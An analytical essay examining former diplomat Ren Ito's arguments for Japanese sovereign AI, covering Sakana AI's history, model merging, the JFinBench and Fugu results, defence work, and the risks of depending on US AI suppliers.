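# Ren Ito's case for sovereign AI in Japan

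## Who is Ren Ito, and what is meant by sovereign AI?

Ren Ito (伊藤錬) is a former Japanese diplomat who co-founded Sakana AI, an artificial intelligence company in Tokyo, in 2023 and now chairs it. In op-eds, interviews and government committees, he argues that Japan needs its own AI capability. This aim is usually called sovereign AI, which means a country's ability to develop, run or reliably use advanced AI on terms it controls. Developing, running and using AI have very different costs, and people who discuss sovereign AI disagree about which of them a country has to do at home.

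### From the foreign ministry to Sakana AI

Published profiles of Ito differ on dates. The fullest chronology is in a speaker biography, *登壇者プロフィール*, from the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives. Ito earned a law degree from the university in 2001 and joined the foreign ministry the same year. After a posting at the embassy in the United States, he worked in Tokyo on US-Japan security and the negotiations for the Japan-EU economic partnership agreement. He also interpreted for the prime minister. He went to the World Bank in Washington in 2011. In 2015 he joined Mercari, a Japanese online marketplace for second-hand goods, as executive officer for its global business. In 2022 he became chief operating officer of Stability AI, a British company best known for Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download and run.

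Other profiles differ from this one. The profile attached to *Can Tokyo be a global hub for AI development?* (2025), an interview from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, lists 11 years at the World Bank. He cannot have spent that long there if he started in 2011 and joined Mercari in 2015; most likely, a translator misread "from 2011". AI for Good's *Commissioner — Ren Ito* and Les Rencontres Économiques' *Ren ITO* both list 15 years as a diplomat. That is roughly right if his World Bank years count as diplomatic service, which they probably do, since according to AI for Good he represented Japan on the bank's board. The AI for Good profile doesn't mention Stability AI.

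Ito's years as a diplomat are relevant to his later writing. Unlike most founders of AI companies, he treats access to American AI largely as an issue between allied countries. He told JST that he came from the foreign ministry and still wanted to "make Japan a technology superpower again."

His partners, David Ha and Llion Jones, came from Google. Ha, the chief executive, led a Google research team in Tokyo and had earlier traded interest rates at Goldman Sachs. Jones, the chief technology officer, co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design underlying today's language models. Sakana AI dates its founding to July 2023. In April 2024 it had ten people and a government grant of supercomputer time, as The Japan Times (2024) reported, and was already looking for defence subcontracts. Its early work was research on combining existing models into new ones and on The AI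 Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers from first idea to final draft. In February 2025 a Sakana manager told a trade ministry committee that the company's commercial business had not yet begun.

Sakana has grown quickly since, and now builds AI systems for banks and the public sector and sells products under its own name. Toyo Keizai Online's *【Sakana AI CEOに直撃】 元Google研究者が語るグローバルAIの現在地* (2026) put its valuation at about 400 billion yen in October 2026. At the end of November, it set up a defence unit, Nippon.com reported in *Japan's Sakana AI Sets Up Defense-Related Unit* (2026). Its shareholders include Japan's three largest banks, but a good part of its money comes from American investors, including NVIDIA, Google and In-Q-Tel, a venture firm that serves the US intelligence agencies.

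Ito told JST that Sakana AI's three founders divide their roles to keep a balance between a "vision for development", which means finding new ways to make AI models, and a "vision for use cases", which means solving problems with them. He said companies go wrong when they force the two together. He did not say which founder has which vision, but the rest of the evidence puts Ito on the business side. He explained the company's choice of investors to the trade ministry, and in Sakana AI's *From Japan, Products the World Will Use* the head of product development recalls Ito coming to him to discuss how model development could become part of the business. Ito was still listed as chief operating officer in April 2026, but by June he was signing as chairman.

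Ito advises the state as well as selling to it. In December 2024 he became one of seven members of the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's AI Strategy Council. He is also one of the 16 members of the national government's expert panel on AI strategy listed in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会 委員名簿*. In 2026 he joined the AI for Good Global Commission, a body of about 40 people from government, business and international organisations, including Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA. The commission sits under the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technology. Sakana AI (2026) announced Ito's appointment shortly before the commission's first meeting, set for 8 July in Geneva.

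### How a model is made and supplied

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which people build many applications. Its developer starts with pre-training, by far the most expensive stage. A training program feeds the model an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it gets good at predicting what comes next. For a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, this takes data centres full of specialised chips, whose processing power the industry calls compute.

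Post-training then adapts the model to a language, task or style, with far less data. Lecture slides from TELESA (2026), a Japanese telecommunications services association, show how a company can then turn a general foundation model into a specialist system. The company adds an industry's data, terminology, rules and know-how, either by further training or by having the model look up documents as it answers. It then fits the system into the staff's daily work. One example is an assistant for corporate lending in Japan, from Sakana and the bank MUFG.

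A developer can offer a finished model to users in one of two ways. It can keep the model on its own servers and let customers send requests through an API (application programming interface), which is how OpenAI and Anthropic sell their best models. Or it can publish the weights, making the model open-weight. Anyone with enough hardware can then download the model, run it on their own machines and post-train it further, and the developer cannot switch that copy off.

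Sakana works at several of these points. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* describes a product that customers call through a single API. Fugu is itself a language model, specialised in orchestration, which means deciding when to pass part of a job to other models and how to combine their results. In a separate project, Sakana is adapting open models to Japanese institutions and customs at low cost. A document from the agriculture ministry, MAFF, lists this project among those with state support. Sakana AI (2026), reporting on a symposium it held in October, announced that it would start pre-training its own models, with a small first one due in spring 2027 if all goes well.

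### Where one country can depend on another

A Japanese bank that rents an American model through an API to help it assess loans has to send data outside its own systems, and perhaps outside Japan. The supplier can raise the price, change the model or close the account, and the US government can order it to do so. Ito (2026) begins *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership* with an actual case of government intervention, the US decision on 12 June 2026 to restrict foreign access to some of Anthropic's most advanced models.

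If the bank downloads an open-weight model and runs it in Tokyo, both problems mostly go away. The copy keeps working whatever happens abroad. But the bank has no right to the next version, and models quickly become outdated. The bank also inherits whatever the original developer, quite possibly a Chinese one, put into the pre-training. Post-training in Japan can change a good deal of that, though how much is hard to know.

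A model that a Japanese company has pre-trained from scratch resolves most of these worries but costs much more. Some remain because the chips still come largely from foreign designers and the data centre may belong to a foreign cloud company. *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* (Tsuruoka, 2025), a set of slides by a trade ministry official, shows semiconductors, computers, data, software and AI as connected layers and notes Japan's growing reliance on foreign computing services. The slides put the country's digital trade deficit at 6.7 trillion yen for 2024. That total includes foreign video streaming and online advertising, so it is weak evidence of dependence on AI in particular.

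Other lists of weak points are longer. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* lists leading models, compute, platforms and the ability to build AI into the physical economy, and counts Japan among the countries at high risk of falling behind. Participants in a defence discussion at the International House of Japan added communications networks and cloud systems. No country controls every item on such a list, except possibly the United States, and even American chip designers have their most advanced chips made mostly in Taiwan. In practice, sovereign AI is a matter of degree, and a government has to decide which dependences to accept.

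### Which parts have to be Japanese?

People in Japan also speak of homegrown AI (*kokusan AI*), meaning AI models developed inside the country. This is easy to confuse with sovereign AI, which depends on who controls the terms of a model's use. A model that a Tokyo company trains on rented American servers is homegrown, but Japan's control over it is doubtful. Conversely, nobody in China can withdraw a Chinese open-weight model running on a machine in Osaka, even though the model is foreign.

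Ito has used the phrase "sovereign AI" since at least 2025, when he described it in *The age of AI soft power* (Arab News) as a call to reduce dependence on foreign technology suppliers in the name of national autonomy. He added that it "does not have to mean that every tool is domestically built." By June 2026 he had defined AI sovereignty as "optionality, not ownership."

Ha, Ito's chief executive, defines sovereignty differently. At the October symposium he named three pillars of AI sovereignty for Japan: pre-training, so that the country can build the technology from scratch; post-training, to fit models to Japanese values; and orchestration, to combine the world's frontier models with its own. In his 2026 op-ed, Ito emphasizes orchestration but does not call for pre-training. One of Sakana's early backers had expected something closer to ownership, predicting in the company's post on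 its seed round that most sovereign nations "will want their own native foundational models".

Some Japanese executives reject the idea. Mikitani (2026), the founder of the internet company Rakuten, warned against "counterproductive notions of 'digital sovereignty'" and urged Japanese innovators to work with frontier firms from the United States and elsewhere. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party has grown uneasy with the term "sovereign AI". Its *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) has a section headed "From 'sovereign AI' to 'AI sovereignty'".

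### What Ito has said, and where

Ito has made his case in short texts for different audiences rather than in a single manifesto. Some of these texts are better evidence of what he thinks than others.

The two op-eds distributed by Project Syndicate are the most reliable sources for Ito's views, since he signed them and they argue a position from start to finish, but newspapers have added text to them. The Gulf Times version of *The age of AI soft power* opens with three bullet points, one of them on "sovereign AI strategies", that do not appear in the Arab News version and read like an editor's summary.

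On 13 February 2025, he testified by video to a trade ministry subcommittee on start-up policy. METI's *第６回 産業構造審議会 イノベーション・環境分科会 イノベーション小委員会 議事録* (2025) records his testimony verbatim. He discussed hiring, investors and government purchasing, and never used the phrase "sovereign AI". The JST interview is also in his words, but in translation. Its English version came out in March 2025, but his remarks about "this year" show that the interview dates from 2024.

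The other documents are less detailed. Ito's slides for a talk titled *Generative AI and the Creation of Large Language Models* are undated, but they link to the US executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, so they are no older than that. They consist of headings such as "National Champions" and "The Power of Allies", which show the topics he was considering but not his conclusions. He also appeared on a University of Tokyo panel in November 2024 with a journalist from the *Asahi Shimbun* newspaper and a scholar of US-China relations. For the government's expert panel of 9 April 2026, the only source is the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第４回）議事概要* (2026). Officials condensed his remarks into four points on industrial competitiveness, robotics and recruiting, so the summary cannot safely be quoted as his wording.

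A change of emphasis between two documents may mean that Ito changed his mind, or just that he was talking to start-up officials one month and to foreign newspaper readers another. His business interests also make his statements harder to interpret, though they don't make his arguments wrong. He asked the trade ministry committee for government procurement, including in defence, while running a company that wanted the contracts. His op-ed praising orchestration appeared on 23 June 2026, one day after Sakana launched Fugu. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Sovereign AI After Fugu* treats that launch as a possible turning point for sovereign AI.

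Readers can also easily credit Ito with things Ha said. Ha told reporters in Tokyo in May 2025 that AI services could become "a bargaining chip for countries", as The Japan Times (2025) reported. He also raised the possibility of a provider that "might turn off their models", in The Standard's *Top Japan start up Sakana AI touts nature inspired tech*. Ito has written about the same danger, using the term "kill switches", but more cautiously. In the 2025 op-ed, he presents it as something that "many worry about". Company posts can also be mistaken for Ito's own statements. In the post on its Series B funding round, Sakana AI asks how Japan, "a nation with limited resources", should build its sovereign AI, but the post represents the company as a whole.

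## Why did Ito say Japan needs AI capability of its own?

In 2024 and early 2025, Ito argued mainly that Japan needed researchers and companies able to develop AI, and a government willing to use what they built. In an August 2025 op-ed, he began to warn that a foreign supplier might cut a country off. He hardly discussed control of data, which other Japanese writers on sovereign AI treat as central.

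### Allies and national champions

Ito's earliest discussion of the subject is in the slides he showed to the Daiwa Anglo-Japanese Foundation, a charity that promotes ties between Britain and Japan. He most likely gave the talk between November 2023 and the spring of 2024. It can't have been earlier, given the links in the slides, and a later date is unlikely because he introduces Sakana through a 2019 paper that Ha co-wrote and doesn't mention the model-merging method that made the company well known in early 2024.

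In the slides, Ito compared generative AI with personal computers and smartphones, which each had infrastructure such as chips, a platform such as Windows, and applications such as Office. For generative AI, he put NVIDIA and cloud computing at the bottom, models including GPT-4, Claude and Sakana in the middle, and three question marks at the top. So he presented Sakana as a maker of foundation models, alongside OpenAI, and thought nobody had yet found the killer application.

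He then turned to governments. Every law and policy his slides link to is American, European or Chinese. He titled the next slide "National Champions", and two of his three closing lessons were "Capitalizing on National Strategic Advantages" and "The Power of Allies". The headings don't make clear whether he wanted Japan to have a champion or was only observing that other countries had them. But together they fit a country that can't match American or Chinese spending, and so has to choose what to be good at and rely on allies for the rest.

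### The ability to develop AI

Ito was more specific when he spoke to JST in December 2024. He said people often call for homegrown AI on security grounds, but "the most important thing is the ability to develop AI." He didn't explain why, but the likeliest reason is that any model is soon out of date, and a team that knows how to build models can build the next one.

Ito wanted Japan to gain this capability by attracting people. He told JST that Llion Jones had come to Japan and that "the second and third Llion Joneses" would follow, each drawing in others. He also wanted world-class companies to do business in Japan, and he didn't say that they had to be Japanese. On this point his view is close to that of Mikitani, Rakuten's founder, though the two view sovereignty differently.

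Ito thought the usual comparison between Japan and overseas made building AI capability in Japan look harder than it was. He preferred to compare Silicon Valley with everywhere else. In his trade ministry testimony of February 2025, he said Silicon Valley had about 70 percent of AI talent and several other centres had about 10 percent each. He gave no source for these figures, so they are best treated as rough. London had Google DeepMind, Paris had Mistral and Toronto had Cohere. He saw no reason why Tokyo could not be another such centre, since some good researchers would rather live outside California.

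Foreigners also still associated Japan with the Walkman and Nintendo, he told JST, and expected good technology from it. But however pleasant Tokyo was, researchers would come only if a company there was working on something interesting. Sakana therefore looked for research directions that were "different but not too different" from the mainstream, and tried to reach them about six months before everyone else, rather than three years. It would pick perhaps ten promising areas, hire one expert for each and hope for a breakthrough in one.

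Ito's main evidence that this worked was Sakana. He told the committee that about half its staff were Japanese and half were foreign engineers, some of whom had moved from OpenAI in the United States and DeepMind in Britain. This shows that one well-funded company could recruit abroad, but it is weak evidence that Tokyo as a whole could, and a hub needs many such companies.

A country can also have an AI hub without having sovereignty. DeepMind, Ito's London example, belongs to Google, so Britain has the researchers but an American company owns what they make. Researchers can leave, too, and the foreign ones have the most places to go. Ito's version of capability protects Japan against falling behind in knowledge, but much less against losing access to a particular system.

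He was also comfortable building on foreign work, and did not think Japan had to do everything itself to be able to develop AI. He told JST that Sakana's model merging and its AI Scientist both relied on things other people had made and shared, and that the company gave its own results away in return.

### Does Japan need a model with better Japanese?

A simpler reason many people would give for Japan to have its own AI is that foreign models understand Japanese badly. Asia Times says more generally that domestic foundation models can understand a country's language and cultural nuances more deeply. Miho Tanabe, a researcher at the Daiwa Institute of Research in Tokyo, includes cultural and social fit among the problems of relying on outside AI in *世界が再注目、実現に動き出すソブリン AI* (2025).

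Ito did not use this argument. He told the trade ministry committee that Sakana had made clear to recruits from the first day that it wanted technology distinctive enough to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic anywhere, rather than the best-performing model in Japanese. Japanese companies would apply that technology to Japanese problems at the next stage. He said this had been very effective in hiring, presumably because few researchers at DeepMind would move to Tokyo just to improve a model's Japanese.

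This was a recruiting strategy, and it doesn't show whether foreign models serve Japan badly. The best recent test comes from Ito's own company, Sakana AI, which published JFinBench on 17 November 2026. It measures how well language models handle Japanese finance. The researchers took the 2026 papers from the highest level of six professional exams, including those for certified public accountants and tax accountants. Because the exams were recent, the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Coding agents turned the papers into 321 questions, and one of the researchers checked each against the original. About 60 percent of the questions are multiple choice. The rest need written answers, which another language model marks when a simple match isn't enough.

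In the main test, 12 models answered without tools. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that reportedly equals OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the main general benchmarks, scored about ten points below it on JFinBench. The models failed mainly because they lacked knowledge of Japanese institutions, which even a model fluent in Japanese can lack, rather than because of bad arithmetic.

So the results partly support the claim that general ability doesn't guarantee ability in Japan. But JFinBench can't show that a homegrown model would do better, because none of the 12 models is Japanese. Three are American, eight are Chinese and one is French. The ten-point gap is between two foreign models, and the higher-scoring one is American. Sakana also has an interest in the result, because it sells AI to Japanese banks.

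The gap also matters for sovereignty, because Japan can download Kimi and keep it but can only rent GPT-6 Astra. If the models it can keep know less about Japanese institutions, Japan gives up some of that knowledge in exchange for control, and someone in Japan has to make up the difference through further training.

Sakana's attempts to do so have had mixed results. Namazu Small, announced on 25 November 2026, is an open NVIDIA model that Sakana trained further. In the company's own tests, it scored 86 on reading long Japanese documents, against 67 for NVIDIA's finished model of the same size and 60 for one four times larger. On short factual questions in Japanese that it had to answer from memory, it scored 8, slightly below NVIDIA's model of the same size and far below the larger one's score of about 25. The extra training seems to have taught it to use Japanese documents well without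 teaching it many more facts about Japan.

Research from outside Sakana also gives reason for caution. In *Ebisu*, Peng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested models on two tasks in Japanese finance. One was to recognise implied commitments and refusals in companies' answers to investors, which is difficult because a Japanese executive who promises to "consider" something may be declining it. The other was to pick out and rank financial terms in corporate filings. Even the leading models struggled. Larger models did only a little better, and adapting a model to Japanese or to finance did not reliably help.

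Some of the difficulty may have nothing to do with Japan. *EDINET-Bench* (Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Sakana project, tested how well models could detect fraud and forecast earnings from Japanese companies' financial statements, which are hard tasks in any language. Leading models did only marginally better than logistic regression, a simple statistical method.

On this evidence, Ito was probably right not to base his case on language. Knowledge of institutions is a better argument, and he came close to it in August 2025. He wrote in Arab News that chatbots could give "70-point" answers to general questions, but that assessing a loan or scheduling a factory needs "99-point" precision and draws on know-how that experts share among themselves. Model developers therefore have to work closely with the people who use their models. He presented sovereign AI as a reflection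 of this need, but the connection is loose, because an American company can also send engineers to a bank in Tokyo. A Japanese company would find the work easier, and the bank might be more willing to open its files, but neither advantage makes a domestic developer indispensable.

### Government as the first customer

Ito thought that if Japan wanted companies with this ability, the government should buy from them early on. After thanking the trade ministry for help with computing costs, he told its committee that a new technology company gains a great deal when government or public services become its first user. Such companies need years to get from basic research through trials to a working system, and they cannot suddenly find private customers at the end. He said Sakana was already working with banks and insurers, but contracts from ministries, and from defence in particular, could sustain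 long research.

The two other founders who spoke that day asked for something different. One, who runs indoor strawberry farms, wanted investment vehicles that could invest around 10 billion yen at a time. The other, who makes batteries, wanted grants of 5 to 10 billion yen or more. Both had factories to build, but Ito's company did not. A contract would give it a difficult problem to work on as well as an income.

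Two months earlier, he had told JST more bluntly that, based on what other countries had done, it was more effective for governments to adopt AI themselves than to hand out subsidies, hold events or adjust taxes. His example was the Netherlands, which he said was using AI to screen visa applications. When people see that AI is good enough for government, they learn more about it and become more willing to use it themselves.

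Ito offered no figures for the Dutch case, and visa screening is an odd choice for building trust, since a wrong decision can seriously harm people who have little power to contest it. Of his two reasons, only the argument about long development times favours buying from Japanese start-ups, because the public would learn about AI from government use whether the supplier was Japanese or American. That argument also implies that ministries will sometimes have to choose a less mature product over a better foreign one.

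### The fear of being cut off

On 13 May 2025, Ha gave a more urgent reason for buying Japanese. At a news conference reported by The Japan Times, he linked his warning about AI as a bargaining chip to the Trump administration's "America First" policy. He said AI was becoming a core part of defence and cybersecurity, and that Japan should know how to produce the systems it needed. Ha treated defence as the area where dependence on the United States was most dangerous, while Ito had described it to the trade ministry in February as a customer that could support long research.

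Ito discussed the danger three months later, without mentioning Trump, in an op-ed that the Indian newspaper Mint reprinted on 27 August 2025 as *Sovereign AI Must Aim to Amass Soft Power More Than Hard Gains*. He acknowledged that many people feared "kill switches", but also gave an economic reason for developing AI domestically. Countries that relied on Silicon Valley for search engines, social media and smartphones had developed lasting digital trade deficits, he wrote, and with AI the losses could "grow exponentially".

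The economic argument is the weaker of the two. A trade deficit includes what a country pays for foreign services but not what it gains by using them. If a Japanese manufacturer pays an American company for a model and saves twice that amount on production, the deficit grows and Japan is better off. The argument is stronger if foreign suppliers can raise their prices once customers have no alternative, but Ito didn't make that case.

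Ito said Japan's goal should be soft power rather than self-sufficiency, and that it should pursue this by building models that other countries choose to adopt. Soft power usually means the appeal of a country's ideas and culture, and Ito extended it to software. He argued that people would consult AI models about everyday decisions, so the most widely used models would have a subtle but deep influence. Many potential users already distrusted Chinese and American systems because they feared coercion, surveillance and loss of privacy. If Japan and Europe could offer models that people trusted, they could win the confidence of poorer countries.

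This is Ito's most original argument from the period, and it fits his view that Sakana should make things the whole world wants. But a country that adopts a Japanese model for its public services depends on Japan, just as Japan depends on the United States. Ito would presumably answer that Japan is more trustworthy, though Japanese officials might have said the same about the United States for most of the past 70 years.

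### Defence

Ito is chief executive of Sakana Defense, the unit that Sakana AI set up on 27 November 2026. Motoki Sato, who had led the company's defence work, is chief operating officer. The company said it needed a separate structure to protect classified information. It had been studying two topics for the defence ministry and its procurement agency: how to combine several AI systems to speed up observation, reporting and resource allocation, and how AI could help intelligence analysts draw on many sources. This work is much like the long research contracts Ito asked for in February 2025.

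The announcement, which is the company's text and not Ito's, goes further than he had. In it, the company argues that Japan needs to develop, own and operate a growing number of critical defence technologies at home, and that companies rooted in the country's language, culture and geography should do the work. Five months earlier, Ito (2026) had treated having options as more important than owning the technology. The two positions are compatible if defence is an exception because a country can't risk losing a supplier in a crisis, but neither text includes that exception.

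Sakana AI has also published limits on military use, which exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, meaning systems that select and attack targets with no human involved. Anthropic had refused the same two uses in its dispute with the US Department of Defense in early 2026. Sakana applies the limits to all its present and future subsidiaries. It promises safeguards on lethal force in technical design and in contracts. It describes no comparable safeguards against surveillance, although surveillance is closer than lethal force to the intelligence work it does.

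For everything else, Sakana defers to Japanese law. It cites Article 9 of the constitution, which renounces war, the doctrine that Japan may use only the minimum force needed for self-defence, and the rules on arms exports. As evidence that these restraints work, it points out that Japanese forces have guarded the equipment of American and other allied forces every year since 2017 without harming anyone. That record shows that Japanese forces have been careful with weapons, but it is little evidence of how they would use software that sorts intelligence or recommends where to send troops. A future parliament could also loosen the rules, which would weaken most of Sakana's limits.

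### Who controls the data?

Defence ministries, banks and hospitals have to know where their data goes and who can read it. Tanabe lists data sovereignty and security first among her reasons for sovereign AI, ahead of technological independence, domestic industry and cultural fit. She uses "data sovereignty" to mean that a country or company manages its own data on its own systems.

Ito said very little about data security between 2023 and 2025. One of his slides for the Daiwa foundation contrasts innovation with "preserving state and individual security". In the August 2025 op-ed, he mentions surveillance and privacy as reasons why people distrust foreign AI, and he treats preventing leaks as only part of what makes a system trustworthy. He doesn't discuss where Japanese data should be stored, which foreign laws might apply to it or what a supplier may keep in either the JST interview or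 the trade ministry testimony. This is surprising, because he was asking for defence contracts. It also leaves a practical question open, because he recommends mixing models from around the world in the same op-ed, and Japanese users may have to send data to another place for each foreign model they use through an API.

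## What can sovereignty mean without hyperscale compute?

The largest cloud and AI companies train models in data centres that no Japanese company can match, using computing power on a scale the industry calls hyperscale. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* describes Japan's supply of computing power as large by global standards but modest next to theirs, and argues for research whose advances accumulate on "national, rather than hyperscale, compute budgets." Ha put it more bluntly in September 2025, when he told the news agency AFP that for a new company building a gigantic model, "the chance of success is actually quite low, especially in Japan".

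In 2024, Ito's answer to this problem was to build new models cheaply from models that others had developed. By June 2026, he was more concerned with making sure Japan could keep using other developers' models.

### Building from existing models

Ito explained the first approach at a 2024 panel hosted by NTT, the Japanese telecommunications group. NTT's *Next-Generation AI* (2024) reports that he said some companies could build a model from scratch 20 to 30 percent more efficiently than OpenAI. Sakana was aiming for 99.999 percent, so it combined existing models instead.

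The method is called evolutionary model merging. Two models that descend from the same original have the same parameters in the same places, so a program can blend them position by position. Suppose one parameter is 0.2 in a model that is good at Japanese and 0.8 in a model that is good at maths. A blend with 60 percent of the Japanese model sets it to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44, and does the same for billions of others. Nobody knows in advance which blend will work best, so the program searches for it. With invented scores, the search might go like this:

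1. The program makes four candidates, with 10, 40, 60 and 90 percent of the Japanese model.
2. Each candidate answers the same 100 maths questions in Japanese. They get 20, 41, 45 and 12 right.
3. The program keeps the 40 and 60 percent blends and discards the others.
4. It makes new candidates close to the survivors, say 45, 50, 55 and 65 percent, and tests those. It repeats this until the scores stop rising.

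None of these steps involves training. The program only has to run the candidates and mark their answers.

In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) at Sakana used an evolutionary search to merge one Japanese model with two English-language maths models. All three had about 7 billion parameters and were derived from a model by the French company Mistral. The search tried 1,000 blends on 1,069 school maths problems translated into Japanese, and the researchers tested the best blend on 250 other problems. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. In a second version, they also let the search rearrange layers, so that text passed through part of one model and then part of another.

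| Model | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Japanese model | 9.6 |
| First maths model | 18.4 |
| Second maths model | 30.0 |
| Merged, blending parameters | 52.0 |
| Merged, blending parameters and rearranging layers | 55.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4 | 78.8 |

Merging with the search reached 52 percent, compared with 35.2 at best for standard merging recipes without it and 43.2 for further training on the same 1,069 problems. The first maths model's existing ability helps explain the jump from 30 to 52. It scored 83.2 percent on the English benchmark from which these problems came, so it could already do most of the maths, just not in Japanese. The models being merged also limit the result. When the researchers merged two larger models with weaker maths, the best blend solved only 34 percent.

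### What did the 24 dollars buy?

Ito told the NTT audience that Sakana made 10,000 merged models, kept the best ten, used those to make 1,000 more, and continued for 999 generations. He said this took 24 hours and $24, and that the result performed about as well as GPT-3.5.

The comparison with GPT-3.5 holds for this one test, where the model scored 52.0 percent against 50.4, a difference of four problems out of 250. Ito's counts are harder to accept, because they add up to about a million models, while the paper's search for the best blend tried 1,000. Testing 1,000 models on 1,069 problems in a day requires about 12 answers a second, which a single rented chip might just manage with models this small. Testing a million would require more than 12,000. So the price is believable for the search in the paper, but not for the one Ito described. NTT's summary may have misreported him, since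 it also has him saying in 2024 that *Nature* had accepted a paper by an AI, but the journal published Sakana's work on The AI Scientist in March 2026.

Either way, Ito's figure covers only the search. Akiba and colleagues note that the Japanese model had already been trained on 100 billion tokens (fragments of words), which they estimate took more than 10,000 hours of chip time. At the dollar an hour that Ito's figure implies, that stage alone would have cost over 400 times as much as the merge. Other people had paid for that training, for Mistral's original pre-training, which was the most expensive stage, and for the work on the two maths models.

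Merging is a cheap way for a country to benefit from other people's spending, and nobody can take back the resulting model. But it works only with models whose parameters are public, which rules out the best ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it stops improving if others stop publishing. The paper suggests that governments could use it for prototypes before paying to train a model from scratch, "if that is even needed at all." Later research has made good blends easier to find, but merging still requires good source models. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a public software library for evolutionary merging and a statistical method that finds good blends in fewer trials.

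### Ito's argument of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos, its most capable models. Anthropic had published its safety documentation for Fable 5 three days earlier. The models returned on 1 July, according to an October article in Lawfare on the Trump administration's de facto licensing of AI. Ito's op-ed appeared on 23 June, when nobody outside the negotiations could have known that the interruption would last 19 days.

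Ito began by arguing that AI progresses so quickly that a lead that looks decisive can disappear within months. Even a country prepared to spend tens of billions of dollars would probably lose a direct race with the largest technology companies. His early slides had included the heading "National Champions", but he now thought that building one risked solving the wrong problem, because a country needs reliable access to the best models, wherever they come from.

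Ito therefore argues that America's allies should first try to preserve their access to American AI. He appeals to Washington's own interest, because allies contribute talent, infrastructure and markets to American AI, and their resilience strengthens the United States. He says allies should also use several suppliers, as they do for energy and semiconductors, and be able to switch between them. He calls this a form of deterrence, since cutting off one model achieves little if the customer can move to another.

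A country that can switch still needs to know what it is switching to, so Ito wants governments to test models themselves, through AI safety institutes and national cybersecurity agencies. Finally, he wants countries to combine their own data with several frontier models, learn what works, and make the resulting decisions at home. He argues that a country loses some political independence if outsiders interpret its defence intelligence or public health data.

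The phrase "safe and trustworthy AI" usually refers to properties of a model, such as whether it is biased or produces harmful answers. Ito also includes the conditions of supply, meaning that users should be able to count on continued access, keep control of their data, and not depend on political decisions made in another country. A model could pass every technical safety test and still fail to meet these conditions, as Fable 5 did for foreign customers in June.

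Ito says that access to a trustworthy system should not depend on political alignment, but he also asks the United States to keep access open for Japan because Japan is an ally. If Washington agreed, Japanese users would have access to the models, but that access would still depend on alignment. A Japanese official might reasonably accept this arrangement, though a country outside the alliance would have less reason to call it trustworthy.

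Rapid progress also supports Ito's case in one way and weakens it in another. If rivals catch up within months, a country that loses one model can soon find a substitute, which supports him. But the same speed makes a temporary cut-off less damaging and a homegrown model that is a few months behind more useful than he allows. How much a delay matters depends on the task. A bank can summarise documents with last year's model, but a cybersecurity agency using that model may struggle against attackers who have this year's.

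### How Fugu combines models

Sakana AI's orchestration product, Fugu, applies the part of Ito's argument about switching. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions that work quite differently.

The standard version of Fugu chooses one model at a time. A language model reads the request without answering it, and a small added component turns its internal representation of the request into a score for each available model. Fugu uses these scores to decide which model to send the request to. To train the component, Sakana ran every model in the pool several times on questions with known answers and recorded how often each succeeded. It then used an evolutionary search, much like the one in model merging, to improve the component's choices on whole coding tasks.

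Fugu Ultra writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step gives an instruction, names the model to carry it out, and lists which earlier results that model may see. In training, a plan scored zero if the software couldn't read it, half a point if it was readable but led to a wrong answer, and a full point if it led to the right answer. On one task, Fugu Ultra had GPT-5.5 set up a server for software packages and then assigned Claude Opus 4.8 to look for faults. Opus found that GPT-5.5's check had reached a server left over from an earlier attempt, and GPT-5.5 then fixed the problem.

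Sakana AI reports that Fugu Ultra beat the best of three leading models (Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on seven of 11 benchmarks, tied on one and lost narrowly on three. Its clearest commercially relevant win was on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, where it scored 73.7 against 69.2 for Opus 4.8. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, it led by only 0.2 points.

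These numbers are promising, but they come from the seller. The rival scores were mostly reported by their own developers, so differences in test conditions could explain some of the gaps. Fugu Ultra can also call several models for one question, and a single model might do better too if it had several attempts. Fugu Ultra's average lead over the next system in an experiment on improving the training of a small language model was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. It did much better at working out the reading order of scattered characters in classical Japanese letters, scoring 0.776 out of 1 against 0.642 for the best single model, though the test covered only 25 pages. The Institute of Geoeconomics said at the launch that Fugu needed independent validation, and Ito's op-ed would also have a government get that validation before relying on it.

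Sakana has since added a third version, Fugu Max, which appears in Sakana AI's *Sakana API Platform、エンタープライズ向けにアーリーアクセスプログラムを開始* (2026).

### Does switching blunt coercion?

At the launch, Sakana AI promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The June restriction did not affect the models Fugu was using, because Fable 5 and Mythos Preview were not in its pool. But the three pool models that Sakana names come from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, all American companies, so the US government could restrict those too.

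Suppose, for illustration, that each of three American suppliers has a 10 percent chance of being cut off in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. If the only risk is a single government order that covers all three, the chance is 10 percent, the same as with one supplier, and adding a fourth American supplier would not change it. Adding a supplier under another government, with its own independent 10 percent risk, would lower the chance of losing every supplier to 1 percent.

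Ito gives technical failures, commercial disputes and geopolitical pressure as reasons to diversify. He is right about the first two, which mostly affect providers independently, because one company's servers can fail while another's keep running. But the risks from geopolitical pressure, which concerns him most, are linked across providers. The June order fell somewhere in between. It applied only to Anthropic, but Lawfare also reported that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so Washington's influence extended beyond one company.

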